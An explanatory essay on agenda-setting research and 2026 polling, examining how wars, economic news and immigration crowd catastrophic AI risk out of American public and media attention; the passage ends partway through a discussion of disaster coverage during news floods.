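# How war, the economy and immigration compete with AI risk for public attention

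## How public problems compete for limited attention

Public attention is the notice that the news media, citizens and governments give to a problem. It is scarce because a newspaper has a fixed number of pages, a legislature has a fixed number of sitting days, and most people have little time for public affairs. Since the 1960s, political scientists, sociologists and communication researchers have studied how a few problems among many gain attention and why they later lose it. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have only recently begun to compete for attention. The gravest is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, through misuse or its own conduct. People who want action on it need the same pages, hearings and hours that wars, recessions and disputes over immigration take up.

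A problem's seriousness affects how much public attention it gets but is a poor predictor of it. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs observed that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest in a problem than by the time it does, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States. He also noted that Americans' interest in the environment had grown, within a few years, much faster than the environment itself had changed. Later, scientists' warnings about global warming likewise drew little public notice until the extreme heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

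### The public arenas model

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk asked why people recognise only a small number of a society's many harmful conditions as public problems. In their account, which researchers still use, a condition becomes a public problem when somebody claims that it exists, that it does damage and that someone should act, and enough other people take up those claims.

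People discuss and rank problems in public arenas, such as news programmes, legislatures, courts and campaigns. Hilgartner and Bosk also counted films, religious organisations, professional societies and private foundations. Every arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at one time. A newspaper is limited by its column space, a congressional committee by the number of hearings it can hold, and a foundation by its uncommitted money, as Ray Maratea explains in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*. Unless capacity grows, a new problem is likely to displace another, as Matthew Nisbet and Mike Huge (2006) stress in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*.

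Editors, legislators and other gatekeepers therefore have to choose, and Hilgartner and Bosk argued that their choices follow regular principles. Claims do better if they are new and if their promoters can make them dramatic, with brief, vivid wording and facts that sound authoritative. Claims also have an advantage if they touch a widely shared cultural preoccupation or if powerful political or economic groups sponsor them. The routines of each arena matter too. For example, a newsroom with daily deadlines favours fast-breaking events, whatever their importance. None of these principles measures harm directly, and a slow, technical or unfamiliar danger may do badly on most of them however large it is.

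Promoters can partly offset their disadvantage by tying their claims to a dramatic event. Maratea draws on the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who found that audiences become more receptive to a claim when it is linked to such an event, and less receptive once alarm over it subsides.

A problem that gains attention in one arena is more likely to gain it in others. A newspaper series may prompt a hearing, which gives other reporters something to cover. This feedback can quickly make a problem dominate many arenas at once. As a result, a few problems reach what Hilgartner and Bosk called celebrity status, some do moderately well, and the great majority stay obscure.

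As a problem gets more attention, that attention also becomes harder to sustain. When an arena fills with similar messages about the same problem, they lose their dramatic value, which Hilgartner and Bosk called saturation. Promoters then have to find new symbols and a new connection to current events, or gatekeepers will turn to another problem. A problem that stays prominent for years has therefore usually been redefined several times.

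### The issue-attention cycle

Sixteen years earlier, Downs had described a cycle of five stages that he believed most important American domestic problems pass through. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and may already alarm some experts or interest groups, but the public pays little attention. A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, then brings on a stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, in which people are frightened but confident that the country can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, they realize that a solution would cost a great deal of money and would also take something from large groups who benefit from the present arrangement, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog and congestion. Interest then gradually declines as some people get discouraged, some suppress thoughts of the problem because they find it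 threatening, and others get bored. In the post-problem stage, the issue receives less attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

When public attention fades, an issue does not return to the obscurity in which it began. Institutions that governments create when attention is at its peak tend to outlast it. The Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal agency from the early years of the "War on Poverty", still existed when Downs wrote, although poverty had faded as a central public issue. He concluded that a problem that has been through the cycle almost always receives more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has not yet discovered. On this view, even a short period of alarm can bring a problem lasting attention and effort.

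Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. These tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, and to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also not intrinsically exciting, or no longer are. Catastrophic AI risk fits this description only in part. Many people benefit from AI now, and a disaster that has not happened has no victims to keep public attention on it. But an actual catastrophe would harm more than a minority.

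The two accounts differ on why attention falls. Downs thought it falls mainly because people see what they would have to give up for a solution and tire of the subject. Hilgartner and Bosk put much more weight on competition from other problems, though they also allowed for boredom, which they called saturation. Nisbet and Huge report that many researchers fault Downs for overlooking competing issues and for leaving the mechanism of his cycle vague. The first criticism is slightly unfair, because Downs did write that by the time interest wanes, a newer issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm and attracts the public more strongly because it is new.

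The difference in emphasis leads to different predictions about when a problem loses attention. In Downs's cycle, a new issue replaces one that people were already losing interest in, but in the public arenas model a problem can lose its place even at the peak of public interest, because something more dramatic has happened elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a fairly stale problem might keep its place through a quiet period because it has no rivals.

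### Media, public and policy agendas

Communication researchers have studied the same scarcity by comparing agendas, which they define as ranked lists of the problems that receive attention. They measure the media agenda by the amount and prominence of coverage over a week, a month or a year. They measure the public agenda with surveys, usually using some version of the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words and which the polling firm Gallup has long used. The policy agenda consists of the problems that government addresses in hearings, bills and regulations.

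In a study published in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues of the day during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the answers with the previous month's coverage in the newspapers, television news and magazines available to those voters, and the two lists matched closely. This influence of news coverage on public priorities is called agenda-setting. In a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counted more than 300 published studies of the effect. In the vast majority of comparisons, the correlation between the media and public rankings of issues was +0.50 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the 1960s as a whole, coverage in American news magazines and answers to Gallup's question correlated at +0.78. The correlation was weaker, at +0.39, in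 a 1986 mayoral election in Machida City, near Tokyo.

A correlation between news coverage and public concern doesn't show which influences the other, because editors also respond to what their readers care about. Experiments can help show this. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder, whose work McCombs describes, showed people television news with heavy coverage of one or more subjects, including inflation, unemployment and defence. When these viewers judged the president's overall performance, they gave more weight to his handling of those subjects than people who had not seen the coverage did. Researchers call this effect priming. When a subject drops out of the news, voters may therefore stop using it to judge their leaders.

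People take their priorities from the news mostly when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it, a combination that McCombs calls a high need for orientation. The correlation between people's priorities and those of television news was only +0.05 among people with a low need, compared with +0.55 among people with a high need. For newspapers, the correlations were +0.29 and +0.68. Relevance is the first condition, and people can decide that a subject in the news doesn't meet it. American news organisations covered President Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky relentlessly, but the public overwhelmingly declined to treat it as a basis for judging his performance in office.

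The policy agenda can also differ from the other two. Maratea distinguishes insiders, who have established ties to policymakers and can press a claim in private, from outsiders, who have to win public support and so need the media. Nisbet and Huge make a related distinction between regulatory agencies, where a few industry and scientific participants settle technical questions with little publicity, and openly political venues such as Congress, where more groups take part and conflict draws coverage. A government may therefore act on a problem that few voters mention.

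Surveys about AI can measure salience, which is the attention or priority an issue receives relative to other issues, or concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue directly, however it ranks against others. A woman who tells a pollster she is very worried about AI escaping human control can still name the cost of living as the country's most important problem. Her concern about AI is high, but its salience for her is low. If each person may name only one problem, an issue can gain share only when others lose it, which is the intuition behind the communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu's zero-sum model. Concern isn't limited in this way, because people can become more worried about every issue at once.

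### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out is a fall in attention to one issue caused by a rise in attention to another. The cause is hard to establish because attention nearly always falls after a peak, and some other subject is nearly always rising when it does. A chart of two crossing lines therefore fits Downs's account as well as Hilgartner and Bosk's. The case for crowding out is stronger if the rival issue arose for unrelated reasons, as an earthquake or an invasion would, and if the decline began only then. It is stronger still if attention recovered after the rival subsided. If interest had simply run its course, attention should have been slipping before the rival appeared and should stay low afterwards.

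In 2000, a food scare competed with a presidential election for public attention. Nisbet and Huge recount that the environmentalist Larry Bohlen sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found traces of StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed. The *Washington Post* published the finding on 18 September, Kraft Foods recalled its shells four days later, and other companies later recalled millions of boxes of similar products. Press attention to plant biotechnology reached a record but was still modest compared with coverage of other science and food stories at the time, and public concern stayed minimal. Nisbet and Huge attribute this partly to timing, since the story broke during an exceptionally close presidential race and the fight over the Florida vote count overshadowed any political fallout.

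Competition probably held the story back, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In late December, after the Supreme Court had ended the Florida dispute, reporters revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known about the contamination since 1997, yet editors did not treat this as a scandal. Nisbet and Huge also point to older causes. News organisations had for decades assigned biotechnology mainly to business and science reporters, and federal decisions in the late 1980s and early 1990s had confined official debate to a narrow range of short-term health and environmental effects. The election seems to have stopped coverage of StarLink from growing further, which is harder to detect than a fall because nobody can observe how much coverage it would have had in an ordinary autumn.

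### Whether the internet made more room

The internet gave claims about public problems more room than print and broadcasting had, but it did not abolish carrying capacity. Maratea examined this through blogs, which grew from about 50 in 1999 to between 2.4 and 4.1 million in 2004. Bloggers needed no editor's permission, could respond to events within minutes, and could link to any amount of supporting material. However, readers did not have correspondingly more time. Almost 90 per cent of blogs drew fewer than 100 hits a day while a handful drew more than 100,000, and journalists and politicians concentrated on the well-known ones.

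Maratea compared two campaigns by conservative bloggers to see what it took to get beyond that circle. In September 2004 they disputed the authenticity of memos that CBS News had used to question President George W. Bush's military service, with the first challenge appearing nineteen minutes into the broadcast. Newspapers reported the doubts once document experts could not authenticate the memos, and several people at CBS eventually lost their positions. In March 2005 bloggers disputed another memo, which described the legal fight over Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman in Florida, as a great political issue for Republicans. No experts backed them, most of the leading blogs showed little interest, and the memo turned out to be genuine. Of the 118 articles that the *New York Times* ran on the Schiavo case, three covered the memo. Two cases cannot show how often online claims reach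 a wider audience, but they suggest that such claims, like earlier ones, needed drama, novelty and outside endorsement to do so.

Maratea's counts for the CBS affair also offer evidence about why attention falls. The *New York Times* published 37 articles in September and none in October. A newspaper has limited space, so a rival story may have displaced this one. But Power Line, a conservative blog with no such limit and a partisan motive to continue, went from 107 posts to 5. Maratea suggests that the claims had become repetitive or that the scandal had lost its drama. Both explanations are closer to boredom than to a lack of space. Competition may still have played a part, because the bloggers had limited time and an election to write about that October. Power Line's count rose again to 27 in January, around the time CBS released the findings of its internal inquiry.

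This evidence comes from the web of 2004 to 2006, before social media feeds took over much of the distribution. Online writers probably depend less on mainstream journalists now, but readers' time is still limited, and that was always the tighter constraint.

### Displacement and attachment

These models allow two different outcomes for AI when a war, a recession or a dispute over immigration takes hold. In one, the event displaces AI from public attention. Such events bring drama, daily developments and powerful political sponsors, which a risk that lies mostly in the future can't easily match. If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, AI could lose public attention while people were still worried about it and well before they tired of hearing about it.

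An issue can also gain attention through attachment, when people present it as part of a larger one, as when they discuss data centres as a cause of high electricity bills. Downs described something similar when he wrote that important aspects of a faded problem may become attached to another problem that later takes centre stage. The larger issue then draws attention to AI instead of displacing it, because the two no longer compete. But the attention goes to the aspect of AI that fits the larger issue, and a debate about electricity bills can go on for a long time without anyone mentioning the loss of human control.

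## How much room AI has on the American public agenda

AI has very little room on the American public agenda, although most Americans say they are worried about it. In 2026 surveys on the country's most important problem, between 1 and 4 per cent of respondents named or chose AI or something close to it. When asked about AI directly, far more people, often a majority, expressed worry or opposition.

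### The size of the agenda

The longest record of the public agenda comes from answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question. In a 1995 study, Maxwell McCombs and Jian-Hua Zhu used the answers from 1954 to 1994 to measure three properties of the agenda. Capacity is the number of issues on the agenda at one time, diversity is how evenly people spread their attention across them, and volatility is how fast issues move on and off the agenda. To measure volatility, they adapted a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis, and counted an issue as surviving while its importance stayed above a threshold.

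According to *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion* (Camargo, John and colleagues, 2021), McCombs and Zhu found in a 1995 study that the public agenda had become more diverse and more volatile since the 1950s. Later work by Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick supports only the finding on diversity. In *A Nation Fragmented* (2019), which covers 1975 to 2014, they argue that Americans agree less about the country's most important problems than they did in the heyday of broadcast news. But when they updated the 1995 study, they found little change in volatility. They also objected to its use of a method from medicine, because an issue can return to the agenda after dropping off it, while a patient cannot come back to life.

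Camargo and colleagues propose a different measure, which ecologists use to count species. The effective number of issues is 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p and p is each issue's share of attention. It ranges from 1, if everybody names the same issue, to the total number of issues, if all get the same share. For Gallup's September 2026 answers, it is about 18, or about 11 if all the economic complaints count as one issue.

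A small number of issues take up most of the public agenda. Camargo and colleagues expect five to nine issues to receive most of the attention at any moment, because people can process only a limited amount of information. In September 2026, eight of Gallup's categories accounted for about two-thirds of the specific problems people named. About 25 small categories, including technology, accounted for nearly all the rest.

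### AI in Gallup's monthly question

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI in its published table. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which 1 per cent of Americans named in September 2026. In the same month, 31 per cent named an economic problem, 30 per cent the government or poor leadership, 10 per cent immigration, 7 per cent the war in the Middle East and 3 per cent healthcare.

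September was a typical month. Tables that Gallup (2026) published in May, together with later ones, cover eleven months starting the previous November. Technology never rose above 1 per cent in those months, and it was below half a per cent in seven of them. It was also at 1 per cent in Gallup's survey of April 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so developments in AI since then have had no visible effect on this measure.

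Some answers about AI may be counted in other categories. A woman who says that AI will take her job could be counted under unemployment, for instance. However, only 1 per cent of people gave any answer in that category in September 2026, and no more than 3 per cent did in any month from March, so it cannot include many answers about AI. The high cost of living, at 13 per cent in September, could include more, since people who blame data centres for their electricity bills might complain about prices without mentioning AI. But they would be thinking about AI as an expense and probably not as a danger.

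A subject can matter politically even when only 1 per cent of people put it first. Crime, education, abortion and the environment were all at 1 per cent in September too, and candidates often talk about them. Established lobbies, committees and party positions keep these subjects in politics. Catastrophic AI risk is a much newer subject and has less of this support.

The September percentages add up to 133 because Gallup lets people name more than one problem. Its question is therefore not quite as strict as the zero-sum model in Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*. Someone worried about both immigration and AI can name both, so mentions of a new issue could rise without mentions of any other falling.

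Most people stop after one or two answers, so subjects still compete closely for a mention. People seem to be naming more problems than they used to, since answers in April 2022 added up to only 121 per cent. But technology got 1 per cent in both surveys, so the additional answers must have gone to other subjects.

### Why a decline would be hard to see

In a survey of about a thousand people, the 1 per cent who name technology are ten people. If a war breaks out and five of them name the war instead, attention to technology has halved, but a difference of five people between two surveys can easily arise by chance. A pollster would need about 4,700 people in each survey to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent by the usual statistical standard. A fall from 10 to 5 per cent in the share naming immigration would be obvious with the usual thousand.

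This is a floor effect, which means a measure cannot register much decline in something already near its lowest possible value. Rounding makes it worse. Gallup publishes whole percentages and prints an asterisk for anything under half a per cent, so the only decline readers could see is from 1 to an asterisk. Between July and September 2026, the share naming the war in the Middle East rose from 3 to 7 per cent, and the share naming technology rose from an asterisk to 1 per cent. The rise for technology more likely came from a few more people happening to mention computers than from any effect of the war.

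Gallup's monthly survey would show at once if mentions of AI rose to 5 per cent, so the question is a reasonable way to find out whether AI has become a leading public issue. It is a poor way to find out whether a war or a recession has pushed AI aside, because mentions at 1 per cent have little room to fall. We would expect a flat line at 1 per cent whether rival issues had no effect on AI or had kept it from growing for years. The StarLink food scare raised the same difficulty.

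Researchers could partly overcome this floor effect by pooling surveys. A year of monthly polls yields about 12,000 interviews, and 1 per cent of those is 120 people, enough to compare months dominated by war news with quieter ones. Measures on which AI starts higher, such as the amount of news coverage or the share of people who say they are worried about it, would be simpler to use because they leave more room for a fall.

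### How the form of the question changes the answer

Pollsters ask what matters most in several ways, and the results can look contradictory if one ignores the wording. The polling firm Echelon Insights showed 1,012 likely voters a list of 16 issues, including AI, and asked them to pick the biggest issue facing the country, then the second biggest (*June 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). In July, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters to say in their own words which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). In February, the polling firm Rasmussen Reports offered likely voters a list of eight issues that did not include AI (*Questions*, 2026; results in *Midterms 2026*, 2026).

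| Survey | Form of the question | Share for AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Own words, several answers allowed | 1% (computers and technology) | Economic problems, 31% |
| Echelon Insights, June | First choice from a list of 16 | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Echelon Insights, June | First and second choices combined | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | Own words, one issue for candidates to discuss | Below 4% | Economy, 29% |
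| Rasmussen Reports, February | One choice from a list of eight | Not offered | Economy, 48% |

The Echelon result is the most informative about AI because respondents chose from a list that included "artificial intelligence". In an open question, people may leave out AI because it doesn't come to mind. Only 1 per cent of Echelon's respondents chose it first even though it was on the list, so forgetting cannot be the main explanation. The rest considered something else more important. When respondents could add a second issue, another 3 per cent picked AI, which put it level with taxes and drug abuse and slightly behind the environment and climate change.

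Polls nearer the election gave similar figures. In NBC News's October 2026 poll, 3 per cent of voters chose AI data centres as the most important issue, and Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, put AI at 1 per cent after the vote. The difference is too small to mean much, and it may come from the wording, because "AI data centres" suggests more concrete concerns, such as buildings and power bills, than "artificial intelligence" does.

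CBS News's *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that over half of voters in exit polls called data centres a crucial or major factor. But voters answering that kind of question don't have to choose between issues. The same person can also call prices, healthcare, immigration and the president major factors, and data centres could come last among the five. Half the electorate could therefore call data centres a major factor without a single person putting them first.

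Gallup's own surveys show a similar gap on issues unrelated to AI. Shortly before the election, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. Yet in the open question in September, only 3 per cent had named healthcare and 7 per cent the war in the Middle East. Saad also found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, which was possible only because voters could rate as many issues as they liked as important. If each voter had to divide a fixed amount of importance among the issues, Democrats could rate some issues higher than Republicans did only by rating others lower.

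The exit polls also don't show that data centres changed many votes. In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed building them in their community backed the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won. But Brown also led among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly. Many opponents of data centres probably belonged to these groups and would have voted for him anyway. Measuring the effect of the issue would require comparing voters who were alike in party and economic outlook but disagreed about data centres.

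A candidate can use the exit-poll question to judge whether voters in a district will care about a proposed data centre. The ranking questions are a better guide to what voters would want a new Congress to deal with first. Neither is a good measure of concern about catastrophic risk, which a voter may never connect with a data centre.

### Low priority and wide concern

Americans express far more concern about AI when asked directly about its dangers than when asked to rank it against other issues. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Quinnipiac question is close to a measure of concern about catastrophic risk, and the share who were concerned was about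 seventy times the share who named technology as the country's most important problem.

That comparison exaggerates the puzzle a little, because "somewhat concerned" can describe a person who thinks about AI only when asked in a survey. But some of the opinions are strong. In Echelon Insights' June survey, where 1 per cent put AI first, 62 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, including 44 per cent who opposed it strongly. More people thought AI would be harmful for humanity (43 per cent) than helpful (36 per cent), and 68 per cent supported a law barring people under 16 from using it. The same voters answered all these questions, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap between these opinions and the low priority given to AI.

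Healthcare again shows that familiar, present-day problems can have this gap too. In the year of the midterms it overtook the economy as voters' top worry in another Gallup poll, according to the Washington Examiner's *Healthcare overtakes economy as top voter worry in Gallup poll*. But no more than 4 per cent named it as the country's most important problem in any month from March to September 2026. People can worry a great deal about a problem for years and still name a different one when they have to pick, especially if prices are rising.

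AI may rank low partly because many people don't expect it to affect them personally. When Echelon asked whether AI would make respondents' own lives better or worse, 30 per cent said worse, 28 per cent said better and 25 per cent said it would have no effect. Fewer people expected AI to harm them than expected it to harm humanity. McCombs found that people take their priorities from the news mainly when a subject seems relevant to them. The cost of living is relevant to everyone, but more coverage of AI might do little to raise its rank among people who don't expect it to affect them.

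Party politics probably also keeps AI low on the public agenda. Daniller and colleagues asked adults which party they agreed with on each of twelve policy areas. On AI, 51 per cent said neither, compared with 33 per cent on the budget deficit, the next highest. Another 23 per cent agreed with the Republicans on AI and 22 per cent with the Democrats. Parties prefer to campaign on subjects where voters already trust them more, as Republicans do on crime and Democrats on healthcare, and neither has that incentive on AI. Hilgartner and Bosk would expect a problem without a powerful political sponsor to struggle for a place on the agenda. However, the lack of a favoured party also leaves AI open to whichever party claims it first.

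People who work in Congress seem to have a fairly accurate idea of where AI ranks among voters' priorities. In April, Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Ninety-three per cent included inflation and the rising cost of living, and 6 per cent included AI or data centres. The two parties barely differed on AI, with 7 per cent of Democratic staff and 5 per cent of Republican staff choosing it. A legislator advised by these staff would have little electoral reason to spend time on AI, even if most of their voters were worried about it. Fourteen per cent chose energy, which suggests that some offices would be more willing to hear about a data centre's effect on power bills than about the AI models it runs.

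## How war and economic news push other subjects out of the media

Only 1 per cent of Americans name technology in Gallup's poll, so that figure has little room to fall. News coverage of AI can fall much further, which makes it a better place to look for crowding out. The limits on news organisations are also easier to observe than the limits on voters' attention, because anyone can time a broadcast or count the stories on a front page.

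### How a large story takes over a newsroom

According to Zhu, an American network newscast in 1992 ran for about 22 minutes excluding advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of the *New York Times* usually had seven or eight. If a war took up ten of the newscast's 22 minutes, twelve were left for everything else. Cable news was already adding airtime, but a 24-hour channel can spend most of the day on one war, and Zhu saw little evidence that the extra time increased the number of issues in the news.

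Newsrooms also have a limited number of reporters. For her doctoral thesis, *Media Storms* (2016), Anne Hardy asked Belgian editors what they do when a very large story breaks. Several described the day of the Brussels bombings, 22 March 2016. The Flemish broadcasters VRT and VTM stayed live for fourteen hours and assigned nearly all their journalists to cover the attacks. The newspaper *Het Laatste Nieuws* even brought in the staff of its website for women. The paper's senior editor, Dimitri Antonissen, said that on such days one news manager leads a big team on the main story, while another covers the rest of the news with a couple of journalists.

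Senior editors also make more of the decisions themselves. *Het Laatste Nieuws* and a rival paper, *Het Nieuwsblad*, normally hold a morning meeting open to all their journalists, but both cancelled it that day. A reporter who had spent weeks on an unrelated subject would have had no meeting at which to argue for it.

Coverage of a story this size then tends to lead to more coverage. A newsroom with most of its staff on one subject produces many stories about it, and editors lower their usual standard for related news, so they publish minor developments they would have ignored a week earlier. They also watch their competitors. Liesbeth Van Impe of *Het Nieuwsblad* told Hardy that if two newspapers cover an issue, it is newsworthy by definition and others will follow. Hardy presents these interviews as an illustration of how editors understand their own decisions. The interviews can't show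 how much of the extra coverage comes from imitation and how much from the event itself.

*Two faces of media attention* (Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave, 2014) defines a media storm as a sudden surge in coverage of one item that keeps attention high for a sustained period. It found that in American and Belgian news, coverage during a storm changes less abruptly from day to day than ordinary coverage does, but is spread much less evenly across issues. A storm about AI would therefore help AI get attention. For example, a large accident involving an AI system could bring in reporters who had never written about AI. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) found that each additional news story affects congressional attention more during a storm than at other times.

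A long war may crowd other stories out of the news for only part of its length. The *Catching fire in the news triangle coding protocols* (2025) set out a rule for deciding when one media storm leaves less room for others. The storm must be in its first three months, with at least 2,000 articles that month and at least two-thirds as much coverage as in its peak month. Under this rule, the war in Ukraine restricted other stories only in March 2022, because coverage fell by more than 40 per cent the next month. COVID-19 did so from March to May 2020. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but the drop in Ukraine coverage shows how quickly attention can fall even in the early weeks of a war.

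### Zhu's model of competing issues

Zhu's zero-sum model describes what happens next, when people who follow the news decide which problem matters most. He wanted to correct a fault in earlier research, which often followed one issue at a time as though news about other issues made no difference to it. In a preliminary test, he found that this method had overstated the effect of coverage on public concern by between 30 and 78 per cent. His revised model is:

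ΔP = b Σ (Mₜ₋₁ × Qᵢ,ₜ₋₁) − c Σ (Nᵢ,ₜ₋₁ × Pₜ₋₁)

Here P is the percentage of people who name the main issue, say the budget deficit, as the country's most important problem, and ΔP is its change from one week to the next. M is the number of news stories about the main issue. For each competing issue i, Qᵢ is the percentage of people who name it and Nᵢ is the number of stories about it. The label t−1 marks a figure from the previous week, and Σ means a sum over all the competing issues. The constants b and c measure how strongly news moves people towards the main issue and away from it.

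Zhu calls the first half of the equation recruitment and the second half defection. He multiplies coverage by people because news about an issue can attract only those who name something else. Suppose 30 per cent of people name a war, 10 per cent name the deficit, and b and c are equal. If the two issues get the same number of stories, three times as many people will move from the war to the deficit as in the other direction. A leading issue therefore needs more coverage than its rivals to keep its lead.

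For an issue at 1 per cent, such as AI, the defection term is tiny because war news can draw very few people away from it. A war could still lower AI's share by reducing M, the number of AI stories, and so the number of people they win over. But AI coverage has grown a great deal since 2022 without raising the share of Americans who name technology, so each story must be winning over very few people. If the model is right, a war could remove much of the news about AI and barely change the answers to Gallup's question.

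Zhu tested the model on the three problems Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991, which were the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC over 48 weeks, and measured public concern using sixteen national polls. News about the Gulf drew public concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again as American forces built up in the region. The reverse happened around the federal government shutdown in October, when news about the deficit drew concern away from the Gulf.

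News about the deficit and the Gulf, however, increased concern about the recession, although the model predicts a decrease. Zhu's explanation is that reporters covering either subject often speculated about the damage to the economy. News about the recession also seemed to draw people from the other two issues, but these effects were not statistically significant. A war that raises fuel prices could likewise increase concern about the economy, and an issue like AI would then compete with two larger issues for attention.

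Zhu concluded that competition is the rule, since four of the six relationships he tested had the sign he predicted. That reading is generous, because only two of those four were statistically significant and the other two of the six clearly went the opposite way. He also had only sixteen polls for 48 weeks, so he filled in most of the weekly figures by drawing straight lines between polls. The three issues made up only about 40 per cent of the problems people named, and the model assumed that nobody moved between them and the rest, which Zhu acknowledged was a weakness. He also warned that a pattern in national percentages doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds in the same way.

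### Rivalry across subjects and reinforcement within one

Most of the evidence on how crises affect coverage of slower problems comes from environmental news. In a 2012 study of thirty years of Swedish television news, the media researcher Monika Djerf-Pierre found that news about the economy, wars and other armed conflicts crowded out environmental issues in times of crisis.

British television coverage changed in a similar way after the 2008 financial crisis. The Conversation's *Cycle of silence* gives figures from Richard Thomas, who compared the ten o'clock weekday bulletins of 2007 and 2014. The environment's share of news time fell from 2.5 to 0.2 per cent on ITV and from 1.6 to 0.3 per cent on the BBC, while the economy's share rose significantly. But comparing two years cannot show whether economic news pushed out environmental news. Editors might have tired of climate change by 2014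 even without the crisis, and the worst of the crisis had passed several years earlier.

*How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* (2021), by Adrian Rauchfleisch and colleagues, is more convincing because it compares coverage with an estimate of what it would have been without the pandemic. They collected more than a million articles published by 34 Swiss news outlets between April 2019 and October 2020. They then fitted a statistical model to climate coverage up to the end of January 2020 and projected it forward. Actual coverage was 46 per cent below the projection, a loss of about 60 articles a day. Swiss users' tweets about climate change were 55 per cent below the projection for Twitter. Twitter had no limit on space, so the fall there must have come from what users had time for or cared about.

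The estimate of 46 per cent probably overstates the effect of competition alone. The model was based on ten months of unusually heavy climate coverage, which included mass school strikes, a Swiss national election and Greta Thunberg's visit to Switzerland, so some decline was likely anyway. The pandemic also kept protesters off the streets, which left reporters with fewer climate events to cover as well as less space to cover them. No ordinary war or recession takes up as much news as the pandemic, which at times accounted for up to 70 per cent of Swiss coverage.

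There are some signs that climate coverage recovered after crises, which would be further evidence that the crises had crowded it out. Climate activists in Switzerland again received substantial coverage in September 2020, when they occupied the square outside the parliament in Bern. In Finland's largest daily newspaper, *Helsingin Sanomat*, climate coverage recovered from brief drops during earlier crises and rose over the long run.

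Issues within the same subject seem to affect each other differently. In a second 2012 study, Djerf-Pierre examined every environmental story on the main news programme of Swedish public television from 1961 to 2010. When one kind of environmental problem received more attention, the others usually did too. Zhu mentions a study by James Hertog and colleagues, which found that coverage of AIDS, cancer or sexually transmitted diseases either had no effect on coverage of the other two or increased it.

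Hardy's account of newsrooms suggests why. Once editors have put reporters on a subject and readers know the background, the next story on it is easier to write and to justify. A war takes those reporters away, while an oil spill gives the environment reporter a reason to return to last year's story about pesticides. But part of the Swedish pattern could have a simpler cause, such as a large United Nations conference on the environment, which would increase coverage of many environmental problems at once without coverage of one leading to coverage of another.

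Issues within a subject don't always reinforce each other either. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, the government and the ferry's owner competed for attention as targets of blame, although both were part of the same story. Such issues may reinforce each other when they add to a common concern and compete when they involve rival accounts of who is at fault.

The amount of coverage catastrophic risk gets therefore depends a good deal on how editors classify AI stories. If a technology reporter covers chatbots, job losses and the loss of human control, a scandal about chatbots could lead to more coverage of catastrophic risk. But an energy reporter may cover data centres and a defence reporter may cover military AI, and neither has much reason to write about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. A surge in AI news that other desks handle would add the least to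 coverage of catastrophic risk.

### Disasters during the Olympics

The studies of environmental news compare periods that differed in many ways besides the presence of a crisis. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg avoided much of this problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) by studying events whose timing was close to random. The Olympic Games don't affect how severe an earthquake in Peru is, so if American television covers a smaller share of earthquakes during the Games, competition for airtime is the likely reason.

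Two storms struck India about a year apart, each affecting about 40,000 people. The first killed 250 people and came at a quieter time for news. Television covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which made relief available. The second killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims received no American government relief.

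Eisensee and Strömberg then examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10 per cent of them. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, the American agency that usually responds first, sent relief to about 19 per cent. They measured how crowded the news was by recording how many minutes each evening newscast gave to its top three stories. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted the former football star O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories together took up an average of sixteen and a half minutes, the highest of that year.

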